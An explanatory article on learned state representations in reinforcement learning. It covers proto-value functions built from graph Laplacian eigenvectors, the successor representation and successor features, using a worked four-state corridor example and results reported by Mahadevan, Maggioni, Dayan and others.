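# Proto-value functions and successor features as learned representations for reinforcement learning: what they capture and where they fail

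## Why learn features from transitions before any reward is known?

Proto-value functions, the successor representation and successor features describe each state of an environment by a vector of numbers, called features, learned from how states follow one another. They are used in reinforcement learning, where a program called the agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The agent ordinarily learns from reward from the first step, but these methods let it start before any reward is known, by exploring and recording which states lead to which. Proto-value functions are the smoothest patterns on the graph of transitions (eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian). The successor representation holds the expected number of future visits to each state, and successor features give the expected future total of other signals in the same way. When a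 reward arrives, the agent uses the features to predict how much reward each state will bring.

### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. This model has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and dynamics, which give the probability of moving to each possible next state after taking a given action in a given state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions.

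For a fixed policy, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum, over all actions, of the probability that the policy picks the action in s times the probability that the action leads from s to s′. These probabilities form the transition matrix P, with one row for each starting state. P depends on both the environment's dynamics and the policy, so a change in either can change P.

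The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of present and future rewards, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives 15 steps later and 0.84 if it arrives 17 steps later (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The value function V assigns to each state the average return the agent would get by starting there and following its policy.

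A corridor of four states, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, is enough to see all this at work. At each step the agent moves left or right with probability 1/2, and if it hits an end it stays put. Its transition matrix P is:

| from \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Let the agent receive a reward of 1 for every step it spends in state 4 and nothing elsewhere, so that the reward vector is r = (0, 0, 0, 1). The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that come next. For all states at once this reads V = r + γPV, which is Bellman's equation for a fixed policy. Moving the second term to the left gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, and hence

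V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r = r + γPr + γ²P²r + γ³P³r + …

Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007), in *Proto-value Functions*, are referring to the series on the right when they describe value functions as the result of rewards "diffusing" through the state space. With γ = 0.9, the first term puts 1 in state 4. The second is (0, 0, 0.45, 0.45), because state 4 can be reached in one step from state 3 and, because of the wall at the end, from itself. The third is about (0, 0.20, 0.20, 0.41), and the fourth, about (0.09, 0.09, 0.27, 0.27), is the first in which any of the reward reaches state 1. Each multiplication by P carries the reward one transition further back, and γ shrinks it. The series sums to V ≈ (1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97).

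Eigenvectors and singular vectors help in analyzing such matrices. An eigenvector of a square matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For example, (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector of the corridor's P with eigenvalue 1, so a reward of 1 in every state gives every state a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Singular vectors play a similar role for any matrix, square or not. They come in pairs, an input direction and an output direction, and the matrix maps each input direction to a multiple of its paired output direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

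### Predicting values from features

A table can hold four values, but not one for every position of a board game or every image from a robot's camera. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) points out that a table also allows no generalisation, since learning the value of one state leaves every other entry unchanged. The standard remedy is linear value approximation. Each state s gets a feature vector φ(s) with d entries, and the agent predicts the state's value as the weighted sum V̂(s) = φ(s) · w. The agent then has to learn only the d weights in w, which all states share.

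The drawback is that the features fix in advance which value functions the agent can express. Suppose the agent describes each state of the corridor by two numbers, a constant 1 and the probability of staying put on the next step, which is 1/2 in states 1 and 4 and 0 in states 2 and 3. States 1 and 4 then have identical features, so they receive identical predictions whatever the weights. The least-squares fit predicts 2.75 for both ends and 2.25 for the two middle states. The true values at the ends are 1.53 and 3.97, so both predictions there are off by 1.22, and more experience does not reduce this error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that an algorithm cannot recover information that the features leave out.

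The best the agent can do is project V onto the space that the features span. Learning from experience may do somewhat worse, but the loss is bounded for a fixed policy. Mahadevan and Maggioni quote Van Roy's result that, when errors are weighted by how often the policy visits each state, the learned approximation is at most 1/√(1 − κ²) times as far from V as the projection is, with κ no larger than γ. For γ = 0.9, that factor is at most about 2.3. Good features therefore guarantee a decent approximation for a fixed policy. The guarantee does not carry over directly to an agent that keeps improving its policy, because the function it is approximating keeps changing.

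Features also determine how learning about one state affects predictions for others. The usual learning rule is temporal-difference learning. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) describes it as a way to learn from the difference between successive predictions, without waiting for the final outcome. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent computes the error δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s) and moves its prediction for s slightly towards r + γV̂(s′). With linear features, it does this by adding a small multiple of δφ(s) to the weights. Because all states share these weights, the prediction for any other state x also changes, in proportion to φ(s) · φ(x). Experience in one state therefore changes the predictions for states with similar features, even if the states are otherwise unrelated.

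### Two states on either side of a wall

Folding the corridor into a two-by-two square puts states 1 and 2 on the left and 3 and 4 on the right, so that 1 and 4 are side by side at the top with a wall between them. P and the values stay the same, but the state with the lowest value is now next to the state with the highest on the floor plan.

Coordinates are an obvious choice of features here: a constant, the column and the row. The best weights give predictions of about (1.95, 1.45, 3.05, 3.55), which are off by 0.42 in every state. They also put state 1 above state 2, although state 2 is a step closer to the reward. An agent that always moves towards the higher prediction would stay in state 1, walking into the wall forever. This happens because, with these features, the learning rule makes an error in state 4 shift the prediction for state 1 exactly as much as that for state 3, and twice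 as much as that for state 2, even though state 1 is three steps from state 4 and state 3 is only one.

Features for a value function should reflect how many transitions separate two states, and an agent can learn about this by moving around before any reward is known. *Navigating through Temporal Difference* (Dayan, 1990) considers an agent looking for a goal on a grid with a barrier. Sharing information between neighbouring cells speeds up learning over most of the grid but misleads the agent at the barrier, where two adjacent cells can be many steps apart. Mahadevan and Maggioni make the same point with two rooms joined by a single door. The optimal value function is smooth within each room but changes sharply at the wall, so standard features such as polynomials or evenly spaced bumps, which depend only on distance on the map, are poorly suited to it.

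### What the agent can learn without a reward

In the formula V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r, the matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ does not depend on the reward, so whatever the agent learns about it by walking the corridor before the reward is known can be used for any later reward. If the reward moves from state 4 to state 1, the matrix stays the same and the values become the mirror image, (3.97, 2.63, 1.87, 1.53). With a reward of 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 4, the values are twice this vector plus the original one.

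Dayan tested a version of this by adding units to the agent's inputs that predicted, from each location, the discounted number of future visits to every other location. The agent learned these predictions while wandering at random, in some runs for 6,000 steps without any reinforcement. The learned predictions reflected the barrier, with only weak predictions between locations on opposite sides of it. Agents with the extra units then learned to reach the goal markedly faster than agents without them. But once the agent had settled on a route to the goal, its predictions shrank to the locations along that route and lost nearly all the information about the layout, a limit Dayan called severe.

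The argument from the formula has a gap, because P depends on the policy and an agent that has discovered a reward will not keep walking at random. If it always steps right in the corridor, the values increase from (1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97) to (7.29, 8.10, 9, 10), and the random walk's matrix does not produce these new values. Features learned under a random walk help with better policies only to the extent that the two sets of values have a similar shape. Here both sets rise towards state 4, but the formula does not guarantee such a similarity in general.

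There is also a case for using the reward when it is known. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes building features directly from the vectors Pr, P²r and so on, which are the terms of the series for V. These features don't use any capacity to represent rewards that will never occur. Mahadevan and Maggioni concede that reward-based features are natural when the agent has an accurate model of its environment, and that they come with provable guarantees, at least for a fixed policy. Their defence of ignoring the reward is mostly practical. An agent that faces several tasks in one environment can reuse the same features, while an agent that starts out knowing neither rewards nor dynamics would have to estimate both, and its errors would pass into the features. This defence is stronger when there are more tasks, and with one task and a known reward it is hard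 to see why anyone would leave the reward out.

Classic linear methods hold the features φ fixed and adjust only the weights w, as *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, whereas in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes the features and usually adjusts them together with w. If the only signal is a rare reward, the features have little to learn from. Designers therefore often add auxiliary predictions, extra quantities that the network must predict from the same features, mainly to improve those features. Many of these quantities are discounted future sums, like the value function, but of some other signal, which the literature calls a cumulant. The cumulant might be whether a loud bang has just occurred, in one of Murphy's examples, or whether the agent is in a particular state. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary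 Tasks* (2016) learned to maximise many such invented rewards alongside the real one, using one shared representation that continued to develop while the real reward was absent.

### Two demands on features

One requirement for features learned this way is that they represent many value functions. Representing a single value function V is easy, because V itself can be the only feature, with weight 1 and zero error. Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, mention this solution and reject it because a representation should serve some broader goal. In the corridor, for example, if V for a reward in state 4 is the only feature and the reward then moves to state 1, the best available prediction is about (1.18, 1.44, 2.03, 3.06), which increases from left to right while the true values decrease.

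Bellemare and colleagues score a set of features by its worst squared error over the value functions of all possible policies, with the reward held fixed. Although there are infinitely many policies, they prove that the worst case always occurs at one of a finite number of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The score still takes far too much computation in a large environment. A companion criterion varies the reward and holds the policy fixed, which is closer to the situation of an agent that doesn't yet know its task.

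This requirement is restrictive only if there are few features. If each of the four states has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the agent can represent any value function. But these features don't help it generalise, and they contain no information about transitions because they are the same in every four-state environment.

Features should also differ when the dynamics differ. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) argues that how much to generalise between two states depends on how similar their successors are, and that representations should reflect this similarity. If a wall is placed across the corridor between states 2 and 3, those states no longer share any successors, however many steps ahead one looks, and the values for a reward in state 4 become (0, 0, 4.5, 5.5). If the features are the same with and without the wall,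 an agent that keeps its old weights makes the same predictions in both corridors, so in at least one of them its value for state 1 must be wrong by 0.77 or more. The agent could learn new weights, but only from the reward, because its features are the same as before.

Distinguishing states and reflecting the transitions are separate requirements for features. One feature per state meets the first completely but fails the second, because those features stay the same when the transitions change. The probability of staying put under a random walk reflects the transitions but doesn't distinguish every state. In a four-state corridor, adding a wall between states 2 and 3 changes this probability from (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) to 1/2 in all four states, but it is the same in states 1 and 4 with or without the wall.

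## How do proto-value functions turn a transition graph into features?

Proto-value functions are built from a graph that has a node for each state and an edge between any two states that the agent has seen follow one another. For both the four-state corridor and the folded corridor, this graph is the chain 1–2–3–4. The proto-value functions are the functions on the graph that change least along its edges. *Proto-Value Functions: Developmental Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, 2005) introduced them as features. In 2007, Mahadevan and Maggioni gave a longer account, which contains most of the experiments. This work predates deep reinforcement learning and its test problems are small, but later methods such as *Proto-Value Networks* (2023) start from the same definition.

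### How the Laplacian measures smoothness

Let W be the matrix of edge weights, with a 1 for every pair of neighbouring states and a 0 elsewhere. Let D be the diagonal matrix of degrees, where a state's degree is the sum of its row in W. The combinatorial Laplacian is L = D − W. For the corridor it is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
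| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying a vector x by L gives, at each state, the sum of the differences between x there and x at the neighbouring states. The single number xᵀLx measures how much x changes along transitions. To see why, write it as xᵀDx − xᵀWx. An edge of weight w between states u and v adds w to the degree of each, so it contributes w·x_u² + w·x_v² to the first term. It also appears twice in W, so it contributes 2w·x_u·x_v to the second. The difference is w(x_u − x_v)², and hence

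xᵀLx = Σ w(u,v) (x_u − x_v)², with one term for each edge.

In the corridor, the vector (1, 2, 3, 4) scores 3, while (1, 4, 2, 3), which has the same entries in a different order, scores 14. The score does not depend on distances on the floor plan.

For an eigenvector of L with length 1, this score equals the eigenvalue, because Lx = μx gives xᵀLx = μ. The constant vector has eigenvalue 0. In order of increasing eigenvalue, the next eigenvector has the lowest score among all vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to the constant one, and each later eigenvector has the lowest score among those perpendicular to all its predecessors. An agent with k features uses the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. The feature vector φ(s) consists of the entry for state s from each of these eigenvectors.

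The normalized Laplacian, D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2), applies the same score after dividing each entry x_u by the square root of the state's degree. Its advantage is that it is directly related to a random walk that chooses among neighbours in proportion to the edge weights. This walk has the transition matrix P = D⁻¹W, and if λ is an eigenvalue of P, then 1 − λ is an eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian. Dividing each entry of a normalized Laplacian eigenvector by the square root of the state's degree gives the corresponding eigenvector of P. In the corridor, if the graph records each bump into an end wall as an edge from the end state to itself, every state has degree 2. The combinatorial Laplacian is then 2(I − P) and the normalized Laplacian is I − P, so both have the same eigenvectors as P.

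### Why the smoothest eigenvectors matter most

The reason for preferring these eigenvectors lies in the series V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …. Suppose P is symmetric, as in the corridor. It then has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and any reward vector is a weighted sum of them, r = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + …, where α_k = e_k · r. Each multiplication by P scales e_k by λ_k. In the series for V, the coefficient of e_k is therefore α_k(1 + γλ_k + γ²λ_k² + …), which sums to α_k/(1 − γλ_k):

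V = Σ α_k/(1 − γλ_k) · e_k

The factor 1/(1 − γλ) is largest for eigenvalues of P near 1, which are the eigenvalues of the Laplacian near 0. For the corridor with a reward of 1 in state 4 and γ = 0.9, the terms are:

| eigenvector of P | λ | 1/(1 − 0.9λ) | α | coefficient in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| (−0.65, −0.27, 0.27, 0.65) | 0.707 | 2.75 | 0.65 | 1.80 |
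| (0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (−0.27, 0.65, −0.65, 0.27) | −0.707 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The reward is spread fairly evenly over the four eigenvectors, but the value function is concentrated in the top two. Keeping only those two gives V ≈ (1.33, 2.01, 2.99, 3.67), compared with the true (1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97), and the error vector is about 10% as long as V. The approximation rises from left to right, so an agent that follows it reaches the reward, unlike one that relies on the coordinate features.

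The 10% error makes the approximation look a little better than it is. The constant eigenvector adds 2.5 to the value of every state, which accounts for most of the length of V but gives the agent no reason to prefer one direction. The error is 28% of the part of V that varies between states. It also depends on the discount. With γ = 0.5, the factors for the four eigenvectors are nearly flat at 2, 1.55, 1 and 0.74, and the same two eigenvectors leave an error of 35% of V. Mahadevan and Maggioni acknowledge that a low γ allows value functions that are far from smooth, and argue that most interesting problems need γ close to 1.

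The coefficient in V also includes α, which depends on the reward. An agent that doesn't know the reward can rank eigenvectors only by the factor 1/(1 − γλ), and this ranking fails if the reward is perpendicular to all the eigenvectors the agent keeps. Mahadevan and Maggioni cite such an example by Marek Petrik, call it somewhat pathological, and report that the ranking suited their own test problems well.

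### Why use a graph and not P itself?

The derivation needs the eigenvectors of P, but Mahadevan and Maggioni see three obstacles to computing them directly. P is often not symmetric, so its eigenvalues may be complex. The agent doesn't know P and may need many samples to estimate it. And P changes every time the policy improves. They replace P with a random walk on the undirected graph. An agent can build this graph from fewer samples, and the random walk always has real eigenvectors. But the graph discards the frequency and direction of transitions, so the formula for V is exact only for the random walk. For any other policy, it only motivates the choice of features.

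The eigenvectors of the graph reflect its large-scale shape. If rearranging the states leaves all edges in place, then rearranging an eigenvector in the same way gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Reversing the corridor, for example, turns each of its four eigenvectors into itself or its negative. A bottleneck makes the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian small. Every split of the states into two groups has a ratio, the total weight of the edges between the groups divided by the smaller of the two groups' total degrees, and h is the lowest ratio over all splits. A theorem that Mahadevan and Maggioni take from Fan Chung's *Spectral Graph Theory* places the eigenvalue between h²/2 and 2h. In the corridor, the lowest ratio comes from cutting in the middle, which severs one edge and leaves a total degree of 4 on each side. So h = 1/4, and the eigenvalue must lie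 between 0.03 and 0.5. It is 0.29. Two large rooms with one door between them have a much smaller h. The corresponding eigenvalue of the random walk is then close to 1, and its eigenvector gets a large factor in V.

### Representation policy iteration

Features alone don't produce behaviour, so Mahadevan and Maggioni put them inside a procedure called representation policy iteration:

1. The agent walks at random, or follows some starting policy, for a number of episodes, and stores every step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state.
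2. It connects any two states that followed one another with an edge of weight 1, and computes a Laplacian of the resulting graph.
3. It computes the k smoothest eigenvectors, which give k features per state. For a pair of state and action it makes one copy of these features for each available action and sets every copy to zero except that of the chosen action, so that each action has its own weights.
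4. It fits a policy with least-squares policy iteration, an existing algorithm by Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr.
5. It can then collect new samples with the improved policy and start again, with a new graph and new features.

Step 4 works with action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and the agent approximates it by φ(s, a) · w. For a stored step, the temporal-difference error is r + γφ(s′, π(s′)) · w − φ(s, a) · w, where π(s′) is the action that the current policy takes in the next state. The algorithm finds the weights for which these errors, each multiplied by φ(s, a), add up to zero over all stored steps. These are the weights at which the updates of temporal-difference learning would cancel out. They solve the linear system Aw = b with

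A = Σ φ(s, a)(φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, π(s′)))ᵀ and b = Σ r φ(s, a).

The new policy takes the action with the highest predicted value in each state. This changes π(s′) and therefore A, so the agent solves the system again, repeating until the weights barely change. It can reuse the same stored steps each time because the policy being evaluated affects the system only through π(s′).

### Rooms and chains

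Mahadevan and Maggioni illustrate the procedure on a 10-by-10 grid with two rooms and one door. The grid has 57 accessible states and 43 wall states. Each of the four compass moves succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The reward of 100 is in a far corner. The agent collected 3,463 samples in 50 random episodes and used 20 eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian with γ = 0.8. The second eigenvector was negative throughout one room and positive throughout the other, and the third varied within only one of the rooms. The learned value function reproduced the sharp change in value at the wall.

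This run shows that the features reflect the walls, but it is weak evidence that they compress much, since it used 20 functions for only 57 accessible states. Mahadevan (2005) gives stronger evidence from a three-room grid of 1,260 states, where 10 proto-value functions gave a recognisable approximation of the optimal value function for γ = 0.99 and 20 gave a fairly accurate one. However, Mahadevan fitted the weights to the known optimal values, so the test measures how well the features can represent the value function but not how hard it is to learn.

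The comparison with standard features began on a chain of 50 states with rewards in states 10 and 41. The rivals were polynomials in the state's number and radial basis functions, bell-shaped bumps that each respond to states near a centre. All three ran with the same least-squares algorithm on 10,000 samples, and Mahadevan measured the distance between the learned policy and the optimal one, averaged over five runs. Smaller is better:

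| features | 5 or 6 functions | 14 or 15 functions | 25 or 26 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| proto-value functions | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| radial basis functions | 20.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| polynomials | 4.0 | 34.4 | 36.0 |

The main advantage of proto-value functions in this comparison is that they were never the worst choice, though radial basis functions did slightly better with 14 or 15 functions. The polynomials' performance collapsed partly because high powers of a state's number make the computation unstable, a problem Mahadevan and Maggioni note elsewhere.

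In the two-room grid, over 10 runs, about 20 proto-value functions per action were enough for nearly optimal behaviour, and 25 matched a table with one entry per state. Polynomials and radial basis functions did worse at every size tried, but they again received only the state's number, from 1 to 100. In a 10-by-10 grid, a cell and the one below it have numbers 10 apart, so these features did not reflect even the two-dimensional distance between cells. The result shows that a poor numbering makes poor features, but it leaves open how proto-value functions would compare with radial basis functions placed according to the cells' two-dimensional positions.

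### A million states from small matrices

Computing eigenvectors directly for n states takes time that grows roughly as n³, which is too slow for large problems. Some large graphs, however, are built from small ones, with states that have two parts and edges that each change only one part. An open grid is an example, because each move changes either the row or the column. The eigenvectors of the whole Laplacian are then products of the parts' eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are sums of the parts' eigenvalues. A 10-by-10 grid therefore needs only the eigenvectors of a chain of 10 states.

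Mahadevan and Maggioni used this on the Blockers task, in which three agents cooperate to reach the top row of a 10-by-10 grid while two blockers move along that row to stop them. The task has more than a million states. The team earns 1 if any agent gets through and loses 1 on every other step. Each agent learned the layout of its own grid, including some interior walls, from a random walk, so the largest Laplacian was 100 by 100. Over 10 learning runs with 100 features for each method, radial basis functions learned faster but settled on a substantially worse policy than the products of eigenvectors. The smaller Laplacian depended on the designers specifying beforehand that the state splits into the positions of separate agents.

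### Continuous tasks and the Nyström extension

In a continuous task the agent almost never visits the same state twice, and it needs features for states that are not in the graph. Mahadevan and Maggioni handle new states with the Nyström extension, a method from the numerical solution of integral equations. If φ is an eigenvector of the normalized Laplacian with eigenvalue μ, then for every state x in the graph

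φ(x) = 1/(1 − μ) · Σ w(x, y)/√(d(x)d(y)) · φ(y),

where the sum runs over the neighbours y of x and d stands for the degree. This is just the eigenvector equation, read off at one state. For a new state, the agent finds its nearest stored states, computes the weights to them, and uses the right-hand side as the definition of φ(x). The result is a weighted average of the neighbours' features, rescaled by a factor that stays close to 1 for the smoothest eigenvectors. The eigenvectors need no recomputing, and the graph can be much smaller than the data. In one of the tasks about 700 sampled states were enough for the features, while a good policy took more than 7,000 samples.

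Mahadevan and Maggioni built these graphs by connecting each sampled state to its nearest neighbours in coordinate space instead of using transitions as edges, with weights that decrease with distance. The dynamics affected the features only by determining which states the walk reached. This rule could link states on opposite sides of a thin wall, which is the error that motivated the method. The features also depend on the choice of distance measure. On Acrobot, a simulated two-link gymnast with a motor only at the middle joint, results were significantly poorer until they replaced each angle with its sine and cosine, so that angles just above 0 and just below a full turn counted as close.

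The other two tasks were an inverted pendulum, which the agent must keep upright for up to 3,000 steps by pushing a cart, and the mountain car, an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Over 30 runs per setting, the best choices differed from task to task:

| task | numbers of proto-value functions, best first | better Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| inverted pendulum | 10 (closely matched by 60), then 30 | combinatorial |
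| mountain car | 30, then 50, then 10 | normalized |
| Acrobot | 25 and 100, then 50 | normalized |

On a fixed graph, the first 30 eigenvectors include the first 10, so adding functions cannot worsen the best available fit to a value function. When performance drops with more functions, the cause must be the difficulty of estimating the extra weights from limited data or the changing policy. The formula for V accounts for neither, and k was still chosen by trial and error. In an earlier pendulum study, *Learning Representation and Control In Continuous Markov Decision Processes* (Mahadevan, Maggioni and colleagues, 2006), performance improved dramatically between 25 and 50 functions. Sampling 500 states also worked better than sampling 1,000, whereas on the mountain car more samples kept helping up to 1,500.

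In the 2007 experiments, proto-value functions learned faster than radial basis functions. On the pendulum, 15 proto-value functions reached the full 3,000 steps after about 20 episodes, while radial basis functions needed about twice as many and varied more over 100 runs. On the mountain car, 25 proto-value functions learned faster than 13 radial basis functions, and adding more radial basis functions made their performance worse. With enough training, both kinds of features performed about equally well on both tasks. Mahadevan and Maggioni tuned the widths of the radial basis functions but not their centres, and rescaled the state variables only for their own method. They call the comparison "suggestive, and not definitive", which seems right. It supports a gain in data efficiency on two small tasks.

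Returning to step 5 of the procedure also helped. The agent learned significantly faster on all three tasks when it collected new samples with its best policy so far and went back to random walks whenever a new policy was no improvement.

### The limits its authors reported

Mahadevan and Maggioni left open whether the procedure converges. They also worried that an agent sampling from its own improving policy might see less and less of the environment, so they mixed old samples with new ones. They considered it wasteful to copy the state features for every action. In a follow-up with one-way doors between two rooms, a Laplacian that kept the direction of transitions did significantly better for some goal locations than one that ignored it.

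A few proto-value functions also cannot closely approximate a value function that is smooth in most places but jumps in one, because each of them extends over the whole graph. Mahadevan (2009), in *Learning Representation and Control in Markov Decision Processes*, tested this on a closed loop of 20 states with a reward in only one of them. The Bellman error, which is the mismatch between the two sides of Bellman's equation for the approximate values, stayed large until all 20 proto-value functions were in use. Features built from the reward did better, and one set of 5 brought the error to about zero, though computing that set requires the exact transition matrix as well as the reward. Mahadevan adds that a policy can be good even when the Bellman error is large.

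*Representation Learning on Graphs* (2019) points out that a graph built from limited samples may also misrepresent the state space. The graph's smoothest eigenvectors then approximate the true value function less well than those of the ideal graph.

Later researchers also used the eigenvectors to discover options, which are longer courses of action that an agent can reuse, and to shape rewards so that learning is faster. *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (2021) lists these uses, along with neural networks that approximate the eigenvectors without storing the graph. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) still uses a truncated basis, taking the smoothest eigenvectors to represent rewards revealed only after pre-training. It proves that the error in the resulting values shrinks as the reward gets smoother or the basis larger, though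 no fixed truncated basis is enough for every reward.

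## How are successor representations related, and what do successor features add?

The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ turns any reward vector into values. Dayan proposed in 1993 that each state's row of this matrix should serve as its features, and called this the successor representation. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows its policy, counting the start itself as a visit. The probability of being in s′ after t steps is an entry of Pᵗ, so adding up all the steps gives M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹. For the corridor with a random walk and γ = 0.9, it is:

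| from \ visits to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.97 | 2.63 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 3.21 | 2.29 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 2.29 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.63 | 3.97 |

Each row sums to 1/(1 − γ) = 10 because the agent is in exactly one state at every step. The distance between rows is 1.56 for states 1 and 2 and 3.61 for states 1 and 4, so these features keep states 1 and 4 well apart even when the corridor is folded and only a wall separates them.

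The visit counts obey a recursion like Bellman's, M = I + γPM. The expected number of visits to state j from s is 1 if s is j, plus γ times the average number of visits to j from the next state. For example, M(1, 4) = 0.9 × (1.53 + 1.87)/2 = 1.53. For a fixed j, the recursion is Bellman's equation for a reward of 1 in state j and 0 elsewhere, so column j of M is the value function for that reward. Column 4 is the familiar V = (1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97). The product V = Mr adds up the columns, each weighted by the reward in its state. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) proves that M is the only solution of the recursion, and that applying the recursion repeatedly converges to M.

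An agent can learn M by temporal-difference learning without seeing a reward. After a step from s to s′, it computes the error 1[s = j] + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j) for every state j, where 1[s = j] is 1 if s is j and 0 otherwise, and moves row s a little in the direction of these errors. Papers differ on whether to count the starting state as a visit. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, leaves it out, so its matrix is P(I − γP)⁻¹. In the corridor this lowers the first entry from 3.97 to 3.30, but the eigenvectors stay the same.

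### When the eigenvectors are proto-value functions

Suppose e is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ. Then (I − γP)e = (1 − γλ)e. The number 1 − γλ is never zero, because γ is below 1 and no eigenvalue of a transition matrix is larger than 1 in size. Multiplying both sides by M and dividing by 1 − γλ gives

Me = 1/(1 − γλ) · e.

Conversely, if Me = μe, then Pe = (1 − 1/μ)/γ · e, so P and M have the same eigenvectors. In the corridor, the eigenvalues of M are 10, 2.75, 1 and 0.61. These are the factors that multiplied the eigenvectors in the formula for V, because V = Mr. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2022) proves that when P is symmetric, all these factors lie between 1/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 − γ), which are 0.53 and 10 here.

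The proof works for any P, but proto-value functions come from the undirected graph, whose random walk has the transition matrix D⁻¹W. The eigenvectors of M are proto-value functions (rescaled by degree for the normalized Laplacian) only if P = D⁻¹W. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) gives sufficient conditions: every transition is reversible, every action is deterministic, and the policy picks actions uniformly at random.

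An agent that always steps right breaks these conditions. Its successor representation is:

| from \ visits to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The undirected graph of its steps is still the chain 1–2–3–4, so the proto-value functions haven't changed. But this matrix has only two independent eigenvectors, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0), and no linear combination of them gives the values (7.29, 8.10, 9, 10) for a reward in state 4. Singular vectors are a safer choice because every matrix has a full set of them. The leading left singular vector is about (0.42, 0.47, 0.52, 0.57), which is almost proportional to those values. Le Lan and colleagues build features from the top singular vectors of M, and their analysis applies to any transition matrix.

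The asymmetry can be milder than this. When Machado and colleagues gave their agent a shortcut that was available in only some states of a four-room grid, some eigenvectors of M acquired complex entries. They dropped the imaginary parts, and the agent explored about as well as it did with the Laplacian's eigenvectors.

### Counting visits to sets of states

A robot whose state consists of joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a table of visits to single states is no use to it. The successor measure counts visits to sets of states instead. For a starting state s and a set X,

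M(s, X) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in X after t steps).

In the corridor, an agent that starts in state 1 expects 1.87 + 1.53 = 3.40 discounted visits to the right half. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) multiplies the successor measure by 1 − γ, which makes it a probability distribution. The right half then has probability 0.34, which is the chance that the agent is there when it stops, if it stops with probability 0.1 before each move. Carvalho and colleagues point out that a network can learn such a distribution with standard density-estimation methods, and that some of these methods also let the agent sample distant future states.

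The recursion M = I + γPM also holds in continuous spaces, but M has no ordinary density there. The agent is certain to be in its starting state at time 0, and a density cannot put positive probability on a single point. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), which introduced forward-backward representations (pairs of networks whose inner product approximates the successor measure), notes that counting visits from time 1 instead of time 0 avoids this problem, provided that rewards depend on the state and not on the action.

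### From states to successor features

Visits to every part of the state space are more than an agent needs if only a few properties of a state ever affect the reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, predict the future totals of those properties instead. They describe each transition by a vector φ of d base features and define the successor features of an action a in state s as

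ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …],

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the base features of the transitions that follow when the agent takes a and then keeps to its policy. Unlike the features φ(s) of the earlier sections, base features have to predict the immediate reward. The assumption is that r = φ · w for some weights w. Every term of the return then contains the same w, which can be taken outside the sum:

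Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

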